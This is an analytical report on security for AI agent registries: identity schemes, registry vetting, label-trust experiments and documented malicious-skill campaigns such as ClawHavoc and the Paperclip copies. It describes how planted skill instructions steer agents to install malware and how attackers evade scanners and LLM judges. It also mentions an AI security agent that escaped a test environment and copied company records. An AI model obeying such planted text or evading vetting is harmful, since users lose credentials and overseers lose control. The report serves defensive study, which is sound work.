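GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, is the main company behind ANS. It announced a developer interface in November 2025. The next month it opened a marketplace that featured "curated test agents", according to TechIntelPro's *GoDaddy Launches ANS Marketplace for Trusted AI Agents* (2025). The live service now follows the newer design. GoDaddy's developer documentation describes the domain check and the two certificates, and its *Discover Verified* adds that every registered agent has an entry in the transparency log.

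ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with eleven organisations supporting it. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) lists seven specification documents, support in the AGNTCY project's agent directory, and a search tool that works with ARD.

However, the standard is unfinished. Agent Name Service's own site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the specifications drafts. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration. That finding concerned sample code and doesn't show that GoDaddy's live service has the same problem.

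Companies have nonetheless started to attach reassuring labels to the results. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* reports that agents in GoDaddy's registry get an "ANS-verified" badge. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*, the documentation for a business software platform, describes using an identity based on domain ownership to indicate whether an agent is "trusted and verified". Tokyo Pocket could pass a domain check, so "trusted" overstates what the check proves. The ANS site has more careful wording, which notes that applications must still decide what an agent may do.

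The Linux Foundation (2026) also overstated what ANS can do when it announced its plans in June, writing that users could verify whether an agent's "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged". Under the April draft, providers must register a new version whenever they change an agent's code. But the draft's monitoring covers DNS records and published files, not the running program, so a provider who changes the model without disclosing it can keep the old registration. The draft lists runtime integrity as future work.

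### The program behind the card

Red Hat calls the gap between an agent's card and the running program the "business card problem", because anyone can print a card saying they are a doctor. Its engineers are working on a partial solution in Kagenti, an open-source tool for managing agents on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines.

Kagenti ties each card to the account the agent should run under. When the agent starts, the platform gives it a certificate for that account, and setup software uses the certificate to sign the card. Kagenti then checks that the signer's account is the expected one. If it isn't, Kagenti either records a warning or, in strict mode, marks the card as untrusted and can cut off most of the agent's network traffic.

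This check stops another program in the cluster from serving a copy of the payment agent's card under a different account. But it doesn't verify the code running under an account. Red Hat warns that an attacker who compromises the system that builds the software could insert an altered card into a legitimate agent, and the check would still pass.

Red Hat is exploring a second signature, added when the software is built, to show which build system produced the card. It expects that an attacker would then have to compromise both the build system and the running agent's identity. That may be optimistic, since an attacker with full control of the build system could probably get it to sign an altered card.

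The approach also assumes that one organisation controls the cluster. An orchestrator that hires another company's flight agent can't inspect that company's machines.

Hardware evidence could help outsiders check which program an outside agent is running. A security chip can measure the program as it loads and sign the measurement, which outsiders can compare with the published version. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a specification for this kind of evidence supported by AMD, Intel and Microsoft, among others. An agent that sends its requests to a model on someone else's servers could still change its behaviour without changing the measured program. The evidence also doesn't show whether an agent can do what its listing claims. For example, hardware could confirm that Tokyo Pocket was running exactly the published code, even though it can't book a flight.

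### How a trusted label changes decisions

Showing an orchestrator an agent's identity can influence its judgement as well as inform it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested this by separating the identity shown to an orchestrator from the model behind it. The "brand" is the AI model that an agent supposedly runs on, not the company that published the agent. The orchestrator starts with four agents and doesn't search a registry, so the experiment measures its trust in their advice and work.

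Mao and colleagues built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios, such as a poisoned skill or a malicious web page. One of the four agents has a private instruction to ignore risks, carry out an attack or seek control, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so harm can occur only if it authorises an agent. The researchers ran eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in up to three agent frameworks, which gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

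In one run, the user wanted to free up disk space, and the installed cleaning skill would delete every cache folder. The researchers had swapped the agents' labels, so an outside model was labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family. Because of that label, the orchestrator let the outside model run the skill, while the real family member only inspected the script. Another agent checked the work after the deletion.

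The table gives averages for the eight systems that used the OpenCode framework.

| False label | What Mao and colleagues measured | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family reversed | Orchestrator receives the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family reversed | Risky agent is given work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Model family reversed | Risky response governs what is done | 18.1% | 25.3% |
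| Model names exchanged | Risky agent is given work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Top and cheaper models reversed | Orchestrator calls the risky agent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Top and cheaper models reversed | Risky response governs what is done | 14.6% | 18.5% |

False labels had a large effect on which agents the orchestrator heard from and a smaller one on the final action. Reversing the family labels raised the rate measured for the first by 49 percentage points and the rate for the second by only 7. The labels may not account for all of this, because the models behind the four agents also change in Mao and colleagues' published comparisons.

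The abstract gives more prominence to another figure. Averaged across the 16 systems, orchestrators still acted on the risky response 72.0% of the time when a second agent contradicted it. This figure doesn't measure the effect of a false label, and contradictions were uncommon. The risky agent kept control after a contradiction in only 760 runs, less than 3% of the total.

In the test most relevant to verified badges, Mao and colleagues used only one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3. They compared the normal set-up with one that hid the labels and another that proved the labels genuine. A language model scored the harm at the end of each run from 0 to 100.

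| Framework | Normal set-up | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Proving the labels genuine increased harm in all three frameworks, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to proof making a label more credible. The orchestrator then has more reason to believe an agent whose label is true, even if the agent's goal is harmful. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results (eight measures in each of three frameworks), but final harm rose slightly in two frameworks.

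A registry badge might have the same effect if the selector treats "verified" as a recommendation. The experiment used model labels instead of badges, so it can't show how large that effect would be. A sensible precaution is to have ordinary software check identities, remove revoked agents and enforce permissions, then show the model neutral names. The model would still have to judge the agents' claims and advice, but a badge wouldn't influence its judgment.

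### The case for strong identity, and its costs

A lasting identity makes it easier to hold someone responsible. On 30 October 2026, an intruder copied many records that WorkOS, a maker of login software, kept in a sales tool. According to CircleID, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS learned whose it was only because the researcher read the company's notice and came forward. If the agent had carried a verifiable identity, WorkOS could have contacted its owner directly. A criminal's agent would have no reason to carry one, so companies would also have to refuse agents that can't identify themselves.

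Strong identity also makes revocation useful. If a thief steals Skywren's key, every orchestrator that checks for revocations can learn of the theft from one revocation instead of having to discover it separately. A registry can also use revocation to remove a dishonest provider, but this works only if the provider can't easily return under another name.

Requiring a domain does little to stop a provider with a bad record from returning under a new one. In the earlier lemons example, an unreliable provider gained $3.70 per task by passing as reliable. If a new domain costs $10, the provider recovers the cost after three tasks. A verified legal identity is harder to replace. The ANS draft lets providers add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation, so that a company's bad record can follow it to a new domain.

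Verifying identity helps much less when an attacker takes over an honest provider. Someone who controls the provider's domain can pass the automated challenge, and someone with its signing key can produce valid signatures until the authority revokes the certificate. Courtney and colleagues propose repeating the domain check at each renewal and watching for changes in the domain's registered owner, but an attacker who breaks into the provider's DNS account may not trigger either safeguard. The registration authority is another target. If one company runs both the authority and the log, a break-in there could produce forged registrations with no independent check. The draft's main remedy is to publish the log's fingerprint on an outside ledger.

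According to CircleID, ANS came out of GoDaddy, and a rival proposal, DNSid, came from Identity Digital. Both companies sell domains, and both proposals are built on DNS, so wide adoption could increase demand for domains. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that a domain makes an agent trustworthy, though it doesn't make the designs wrong.

Stricter checks would exclude some honest providers. A large airline can supply company documents, but a student who has built a good restaurant guide may have no company. The ANS draft keeps such evidence optional but lets it raise a provider's identity score, so small providers could be listed and still lose work to larger ones. A registry could limit this harm by requiring proof of legal identity only for agents that handle payments, passports or other sensitive data.

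## What has been found in live registries

Attackers have used public skill registries to spread malware since at least January 2026. Researchers know much less about hostile agents. It is also often unclear whether a person or a model picked a harmful listing, which matters because the experiments on retrievers and selectors measured only models' choices.

### The 310 public agent cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues surveyed A2A agents by requesting the standard card file from each of 36.1 million domains in a March 2026 index of the web. They kept 310 cards that contained all eight mandatory fields. Two annotators independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 cards and disagreed on whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After discussing these, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious, the emc2ai.io card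 that recommends its own agent.

About 9% of the 310 cards looked untrustworthy, but the annotators called only one malicious, and it was a sales pitch. Even if the cards were a random sample of public agents, finding one malicious card would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

The annotators judged only the text and never ran the agents. If Tokyo Pocket falsely claimed to book flights, its card would probably still look benign, as would the card of an agent that books flights properly but also copies every passport number. Some of the 27 suspicious cards may belong to honest companies that exaggerate in their marketing. The labels also provide no evidence of whether any orchestrator ever read a card or chose the agent. Yu and colleagues' survey of 32,000 marketplace descriptions covered about a hundred times as many listings but had the same limitation.

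Probing domains finds only the agents that publish a card at the standard address. It misses cards in a company's private registry, cards entered directly in an orchestrator's settings, and cards stored by a hosted registry. The scan probably also missed agents on subdomains, because its list contained registered domains. Cards in the 2025 format may also have failed the check for mandatory fields.

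The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are in use. It also leaves out the hosted registries in which unfamiliar providers compete for selection, where a ranking attack would be most useful.

### ClawHavoc

The largest early attack on a skill registry took place on ClawHub. Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 skills there in early February and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

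The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters and similar software. Their documentation looked professional but included a fake prerequisite. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan, and run the program inside. Mac users were told to copy a script from a web page and paste it into the Terminal. The script installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

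Koi's list includes 57 YouTube skills, each named with one of three base names and a random suffix. This looks like the flooding in Jawad and Brunel's experiment, but Koi doesn't report search rankings, so we can't tell whether the copies displaced legitimate skills in search results.

Other investigators counted the same wave differently. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 in the last days of January and another 386 by 2 February, all connected to a server that Koi also identified. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

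People, rather than agents, probably chose most of the skills installed in ClawHavoc. The instruction to paste a script into the Terminal suits a human reader. Some skills also had names that were misspellings of ClawHub's command-line tool, and people make typing errors far more often than models do. But agents can install skills too, and Alex, the OpenClaw agent that narrates Koi's report, describes regularly installing them from ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite that "the user or agent" had to install. Neither source reports what share of the skills were installed by people and what share by agents.

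A few of the skills needed no fake prerequisite. Two that searched a prediction market contained working code with a hidden back door that opened whenever a search ran. An agent that ran a search with either skill would have given the attacker control of the machine, no matter who had installed the skill.

### Clean copies that later turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker built up an audience with harmless skills before adding malware.

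1. On 2 July, the attacker registered a lookalike domain and copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills.
2. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh. They were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.
3. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious set-up guide to the skills. That day they were eighth on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills.
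4. On 2 August, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code-hosting site GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The install counters then totalled more than 1.7 million.

A check on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with the skills. Even after the switch, the main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in a secondary file, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that followed them downloaded a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

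Zenity doesn't know how many users the attack affected, and the 1.7 million installs are not a count of victims. That total adds up the counters of several skills, so a developer who installed six of them counts six times, and many agents may never have opened the set-up guide. People can also fake such counters, as they have on ClawHub. If the totals for 11 July and 2 August cover the same skills, though, about 97% of the installs came after the switch.

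The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days.

Zenity's install figures don't distinguish installs by people from installs by agents. A familiar name and a place on the trending list could have attracted either. But after installation, the attack depended on a model. The set-up guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine package. When Zenity ran the skills in a test environment, the attacker's server delivered the malware.

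This text comes from a real attack and was written to make a model prefer hostile software to the genuine version. But the model had already loaded the skill, so the case provides little evidence about how models choose between listings.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers had reserved for later.

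### Why the published rates differ so much

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than a third. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted.

The security company Snyk (2026) announced that it had found prompt injection in 36% of skills, along with 1,467 malicious payloads. According to daily.dev's summary, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, found at least one security flaw in 36.82% of them, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Since 36.82% of 3,984 is 1,467, the announced number of malicious payloads appears to be a count of skills with any flaw. The 76 confirmed payloads amount to about 1.9% of the number of skills scanned.

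*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, applied a much stricter standard to 98,380 skills collected from two community registries in January 2026. The researchers searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, with help from GPT-5.2, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, where 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries removed all 157.

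That figure is best read as a minimum. Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each run to 60 seconds. Malware that waits for a particular task, as the Paperclip copies did, could easily have escaped detection.

The antivirus company ESET (2026) scanned nearly 900,000 skills between March and May. It classed more than 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) covered these findings and refers to agents in its headline, but ESET counted skills.

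| Source | Skills checked | What the team counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | 7.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Suspicious | More than 25,000 | 2.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 | 1.9% |
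| ESET | About 900,000 | Malicious | More than 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed by running the skill | 157 | 0.16% |

Definitions of "malicious" also vary. ESET's category includes a video tool that loads the user's access key for a Google service, because its author could later change the skill to steal the key. It also includes tools for simulated attacks, which authorised security testers use. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it showed signs of intentional abuse.

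The measured malicious share also depends on which registry is examined and when. Koi examined a small registry during an attack, while Liu and colleagues used much larger collections that index public code from across GitHub. Bitdefender, another security company, put the malicious share of OpenClaw skills at about 17% in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a figure of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, "roughly 20%" of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000. Koi counted a similar number, 824, but out of more than 10,700 skills, or 7.7%.

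One attacker can dominate any of these counts. A single campaign was behind 98% of Koi's first 341 skills, and a single actor 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The share of malicious listings therefore depends partly on how many copies an attacker uploads.

During the three months, the number of malicious skills ESET found grew from about 600 to more than 3,000, while the number it had scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Users may still have faced more danger, since that share doesn't account for how many people install each skill.

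JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, published in May 2026, reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, counted after the company removed many false positives. The report doesn't give the number of skills scanned, so we can't calculate a rate. JFrog also warns against judging danger by volume. In one attack on npm, a large registry of JavaScript code, eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets, while a campaign of about 80,000 packages did no direct harm to users.

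Koi, Zenity, ESET, JFrog and Snyk all sell security products, and Koi's report ends by promoting its own skill scanner. They benefit from alarming numbers, which is a reason to prefer confirmed cases to headline rates. Their commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the attacks themselves, because Koi and Zenity published technical details that others can check, and Liu and colleagues, who had no product to sell, also found real malware.

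### Has an orchestrator been steered to a hostile agent?

None of these investigations documents an orchestrator that chose a hostile agent in normal use because of the agent's description. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues didn't test any deployed orchestrator, and the other teams studied skills.

The closest case is the OpenClaw agent that automatically picked Silverfort's test skill on ClawHub. Its choice depended on fake downloads rather than persuasive wording.

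Models also choose among skills that someone has already installed. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills and describes one that sent financial queries through a server the attacker controlled. The agent used that server for every request that matched the skill, so the model's decision to use the skill exposed details such as stock symbols and portfolio identifiers to the attacker, even if a person had installed it.

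Attackers have also started to exploit how models choose ordinary software. Philip writes in *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code can select and download code packages on their own. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers register those names so that the agent downloads their code. The attackers don't need a description to manipulate the model's choice.

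The lack of a confirmed case involving agents is only weak evidence that orchestrators are safe. The open market for agents is still small, and skills give attackers easier access because they can run directly on the victim's machine. A manipulated selection would also be harder to discover than malware, which leaves files and network traffic. To show that a description caused a bad selection, an investigator would need a record of every listing the model read and would have to repeat the selection without the suspect wording.

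## How registries vet listings, and what vetting misses

Vetting means the checks that a registry runs on a listing before or after publishing it. A registry is well placed to run them because it handles every submission, while an orchestrator sees only a shortlist. The most detailed public account of vetting comes from ClawHub, which lists skills submitted as files that software can read. The same checks can inspect much less of an agent, because the registry receives only a card and an address.

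### From submission to verdict

A full pipeline has five steps, though not every registry runs all of them.

1. Software checks the format, such as whether every mandatory field is present. This stops broken listings but not false ones.
2. Fixed rules look for known warning signs, such as invisible characters or requests for passwords. Rules give the same answer every time and can't fall for a prompt injection, but they don't understand meaning.
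3. A language model reads the listing and judges whether its parts fit together. It might notice that a weather skill has no reason to ask for a cryptocurrency wallet.
4. A malware scanner compares the files with known malicious ones and may analyse new ones.
5. The registry combines the findings, then publishes the listing, publishes it with a warning or blocks it.

ClawHub added malware scanning after the first wave of malicious skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill and looks for a match at VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus products. If it finds no match, ClawHub uploads the skill for analysis by a language model, which OpenClaw identifies as Google's Gemini. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, added a warning to suspicious ones, and blocked downloads of malicious ones.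 It also rescans every active skill daily.

The pipeline has since grown. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes a reviewer called ClawScan, which weighs the other scanners' findings and checks whether a skill's name, summary, permissions and contents match what users would expect. A skill can receive one of four verdicts: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill would have. For example, a legitimate skill that publishes posts to a user's account may get a verdict of Review and a risk level of Medium because it can act in the user's name.

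By September 2026, OpenClaw had added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. The scanner supplies evidence to ClawScan but can't block a skill itself. It couldn't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub began rejecting any skill that contained them. The rule is sensible because the lack of a warning isn't evidence that a file is safe if the scanner couldn't read it.

With a remote agent, the malware scanner has no program to scan, and the language model can read only the provider's claims. If Tokyo Pocket were a skill, a reviewer could see that its instructions contain no way to book a flight. Because it is a remote agent, the reviewer sees only its card, which can be coherent even though the agent can't book a flight.

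### What four registries review

The official MCP Registry, which lists servers that offer tools, does the least vetting. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher must prove that it controls the name it publishes under, and free-text fields must meet length and format limits. The registry leaves scanning server code to others. When Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry, it asked the community to flag spam, malicious code and impersonation so that maintainers could remove them.

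The moderation policy of the Model Context Protocol registry advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but leave up low-quality servers and those with security flaws. Their definition of spam includes servers whose descriptions are full of marketing copy unrelated to the implementation, so the most blatant exaggeration of capabilities breaks the rules.

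Google Cloud Marketplace, a shop for business software, is much more selective. Providers nominate an agent through a Google Cloud representative and must submit its agent card for validation. Google Cloud's publishing guide lists further reviews of the product's details, pricing, technical integration, security and business case. Google Cloud also bans known vulnerabilities and malicious code, and requires a new review after changes that affect compliance.

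| | MCP Registry | ClawHub | Google Cloud Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Tool servers | Skills and plugins | Agents, among other products |
| Who can publish | Anyone who controls the name | Open to publishers | Companies that Google accepts |
| Main checks before listing | Name and format | Contents, permissions and malware | Agent card, integration, security and business case |
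| Main checks afterwards | User reports and manual removal | Daily scans, user reports and staff review | New review after some changes |

AWS Marketplace, Amazon's equivalent, gives buyers more information to judge agents for themselves. According to AWS's *Discovering AI agents and tools*, each listing includes technical specifications, compliance certificates and customer ratings. In April 2026, AWS added security policies for online software, covering data protection, vulnerabilities and incident handling.

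These reviews mostly concern security and whether the product works with the platform. An agent can meet these requirements and still be bad at its task, such as booking flights. Google Cloud has a separate designation for agents that meet its "highest standards for performance and quality", which implies that an ordinary listing doesn't certify that an agent meets them.

### SecCard: a vetting pipeline for agent cards

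Guirao Aguilera and colleagues surveyed 310 public agent cards and, in the same paper, presented SecCard, which vets such cards. They designed SecCard around ten types of attack in three groups.

| Group | Attack type | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Explicit instructions to the orchestrator |
| | Ranking manipulation | Exaggerated claims and unsupported figures |
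| | Evaluator manipulation | Text aimed at the model that vets the card |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Misleading claims about what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Abilities that seem harmless alone but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Abilities that don't fit the stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike characters or unusual encodings |
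| | Context pollution | Large amounts of irrelevant text |
| | URL pivot | An address that leads to an unexpected destination |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details |

SecCard's first layer checks that the card has the eight required A2A fields. The second layer has two independent parts. One uses fixed rules to add up points for warning signs, and labels the card benign if it has fewer than three points, suspicious if it has three to seven, and malicious if it has eight or more. The other is a language model, called the judge, which reads the card and gives one of the same three labels. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that hijacks it can corrupt the verdict but can't send data anywhere.

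The team lets each operator decide how to combine the two verdicts. All its published detection rates are for the judge alone, so they don't show how much the fixed rules would add.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges in three tests. The first used the 310 real cards, 28 of which human annotators had labelled suspicious or malicious. The second used ten altered copies of each of 60 benign real cards, one for each attack type. The third used 260 fake cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of them benign. In the second and third tests, judges had to label a malicious card "malicious" to get credit, but could label a suspicious card either "suspicious" or "malicious".

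The table gives recall (the share of bad cards caught) and the false-positive rate (the share of good cards wrongly flagged).

| Judge | Real cards: recall | Real cards: false positives | Altered cards: recall | Unaltered originals: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
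| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

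The abstract leads with GPT-5.5's 97.0% recall at a 1.7% false-positive rate. That false-positive rate is very imprecise because it represents one card out of 60. It may also be too low. The team describes the 60 originals as a random sample of the benign real cards, but several judges flagged far fewer of them than would be expected from a random sample. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 25.9% of all the benign cards, so it should have flagged about 15 of the 60, but it flagged only three. Either the 60 cards were unusually easy or something about the test differed. GPT-5.5's 5.0% false-positive rate on the full set of 282 benign cards is a better guide to what a registry could expect.

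Only one of the 28 bad cards among the real ones was malicious, so recall on the real cards mainly measures how closely each judge agreed with the annotators about which marketing was suspicious. Phi-4 caught all 28, but it also flagged nearly half of the honest cards.

On the synthetic cards, the nine judges caught an average of 83% of indirect injections, which contain commands, but only 51% of ranking manipulation, which relies on boasts. This is consistent with the difficulty of telling an honest advertisement from a dishonest one. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the ranking manipulation, while Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo caught 17%.

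The judge could detect skill deception only if a card's text gave it away, because the synthetic cards had no agents behind them. A short, tidy and false claim to book flights contains no such clue, so the results don't show that a judge can detect lies in general. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that SecCard doesn't check how an agent behaves. They also leave for future work attackers who keep changing a card in response to the defence, so all these rates describe attackers who don't adapt.

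### If one listing in a thousand is bad

A check with good recall and few false positives can still raise mostly false alarms, because good listings vastly outnumber bad ones. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of listings that are bad, the share of flagged listings that really are bad is

(r × p) / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Take GPT-5.5's results on the real cards, 89.3% and 5.0%, and suppose that one listing in 1,000 is bad. In a registry of 100,000 listings, the judge would be expected to produce these results:

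| | Bad listings | Good listings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 4,995 | 5,084 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 94,905 | 94,916 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 89 of the 5,084 flagged listings, about 1.8%, are bad. In the survey, 64% of the same judge's flags were correct because a much larger share of the cards, 9%, were bad. If one listing in 1,000 is bad, the judge's false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct.

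The judge is still useful, because a flagged listing is nearly 18 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random, and an unflagged listing has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being bad. But flagged listings still need to be investigated, since a registry that blocked them all would remove 56 honest listings for each bad one. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the first pass would take about 424 hours.

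A judge that flags fewer listings may suit a large registry better. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 82.1% of bad listings and wrongly flagged 0.7% of good ones. At those rates, the registry would miss 18 bad listings instead of 11 but wrongly flag about 700 good ones instead of 4,995, so about one flag in ten would be correct. The 0.7% is based on only two wrongly flagged cards, though, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher.

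Requiring two judges to agree would make a larger share of flags correct if the judges' errors were independent. If each had GPT-5.5's rates, the pair would then catch 80% of bad listings and wrongly flag 0.25% of good ones, so 24% of their flags would be correct. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because an honest card with pushy marketing would probably mislead both. Scanners for skills also often disagree. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that seven of them agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. A registry that required all seven to agree would therefore block almost nothing.

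### Published with a warning

ClawHub's middle verdicts reduce the harm from false alarms, since a doubtful listing stays up with a warning to users. Saha and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this approach. They built their own copy of ClawHub's vetting, with fixed rules, a language model reviewer and VirusTotal, and validated its verdicts against ClawHub's. They ran everything on their own machines and never uploaded a malicious skill to a public registry.

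Of the 100 ClawHub skills used in the other experiments, 47 were in English and passed all three checks. GPT-5 wrote two plain, direct malicious instructions for each of these, which produced 94 malicious skills.

None of the directly malicious skills got a clean verdict, but the pipeline rated only 68% of them malicious. It rated the other 32% "suspicious", and a policy that blocks only skills rated malicious would have left them available with a warning. Rewording the instructions and incomplete review each raised the share that escaped blocking, and in the worst case the pipeline blocked none of the bad skills.

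A registry could also block suspicious skills, but it would lose many honest ones. Fewer than half of the 100 original skills, which were among the most popular in their categories, passed the first selection. Some failed only because they weren't in English, and Saha and colleagues don't break down the failures by reason. But the result suggests that the "suspicious" label is common among popular skills, and users soon learn to ignore a warning they see often.

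Saha and colleagues recommend that registries review every skill in full and treat suspicious verdicts more strictly. ClawHub has added scanners since their test, so its current rates may differ. Outside the laboratory, Unit 42 found a malicious skill on the live registry that had got past both ClawScan and VirusTotal.

### The gap between review and use

A scanner examines a listing at one moment, but an orchestrator may use it months later. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a test of this gap (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR wrote a skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. The skill contained no harmful instructions, but it sent agents to an outside web page for set-up steps. AIR controlled that page, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation.

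AIR submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills whose GitHub repository had about 36,000 stars from users. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the outside page so that agents would download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

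AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. Nobody else has confirmed these claims. AIR also had a reason to make the test look dramatic, because it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills and promoted it in the same write-up.

We can accept that this gap in vetting exists without accepting the figure of 26,000, because the method itself has better support. The Hacker News notes that the scanners, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, examine only the files submitted to them. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. Real attackers had also been keeping harmful files on outside sites for months.

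AIR found its users through an advertisement, so the test provides little evidence about how models choose between listings. But the gap in vetting that it exposed is wider for agents than for skills. AIR's skill depended on one outside page, whereas a remote agent runs entirely outside the registry, so its provider can replace the whole program without changing the card.

### Pinning, re-scanning and revocation

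Version pinning keeps an orchestrator on the exact version that someone reviewed until someone approves a new one. It works only if a version can't change after publication. The MCP Registry enforces this for its listings by requiring a new version number for any change, according to its FAQ.

Whether pinning or a repeat scan helps depends on where the change happens.

| What changes after the review | Pinned version | Repeat scan of the listing |
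|---|---|---|
| A file inside a skill, as in the Paperclip campaign | The orchestrator keeps the clean file | Can catch the new file |
| A web page that the skill relies on, as in AIR's test | No protection | Misses it unless the scanner also reads the page |
| The program behind a remote agent's card | No protection | Misses it |
| Nothing, because the listing was malicious from the start | The orchestrator keeps the malicious version | Can catch it if the scanner has improved |

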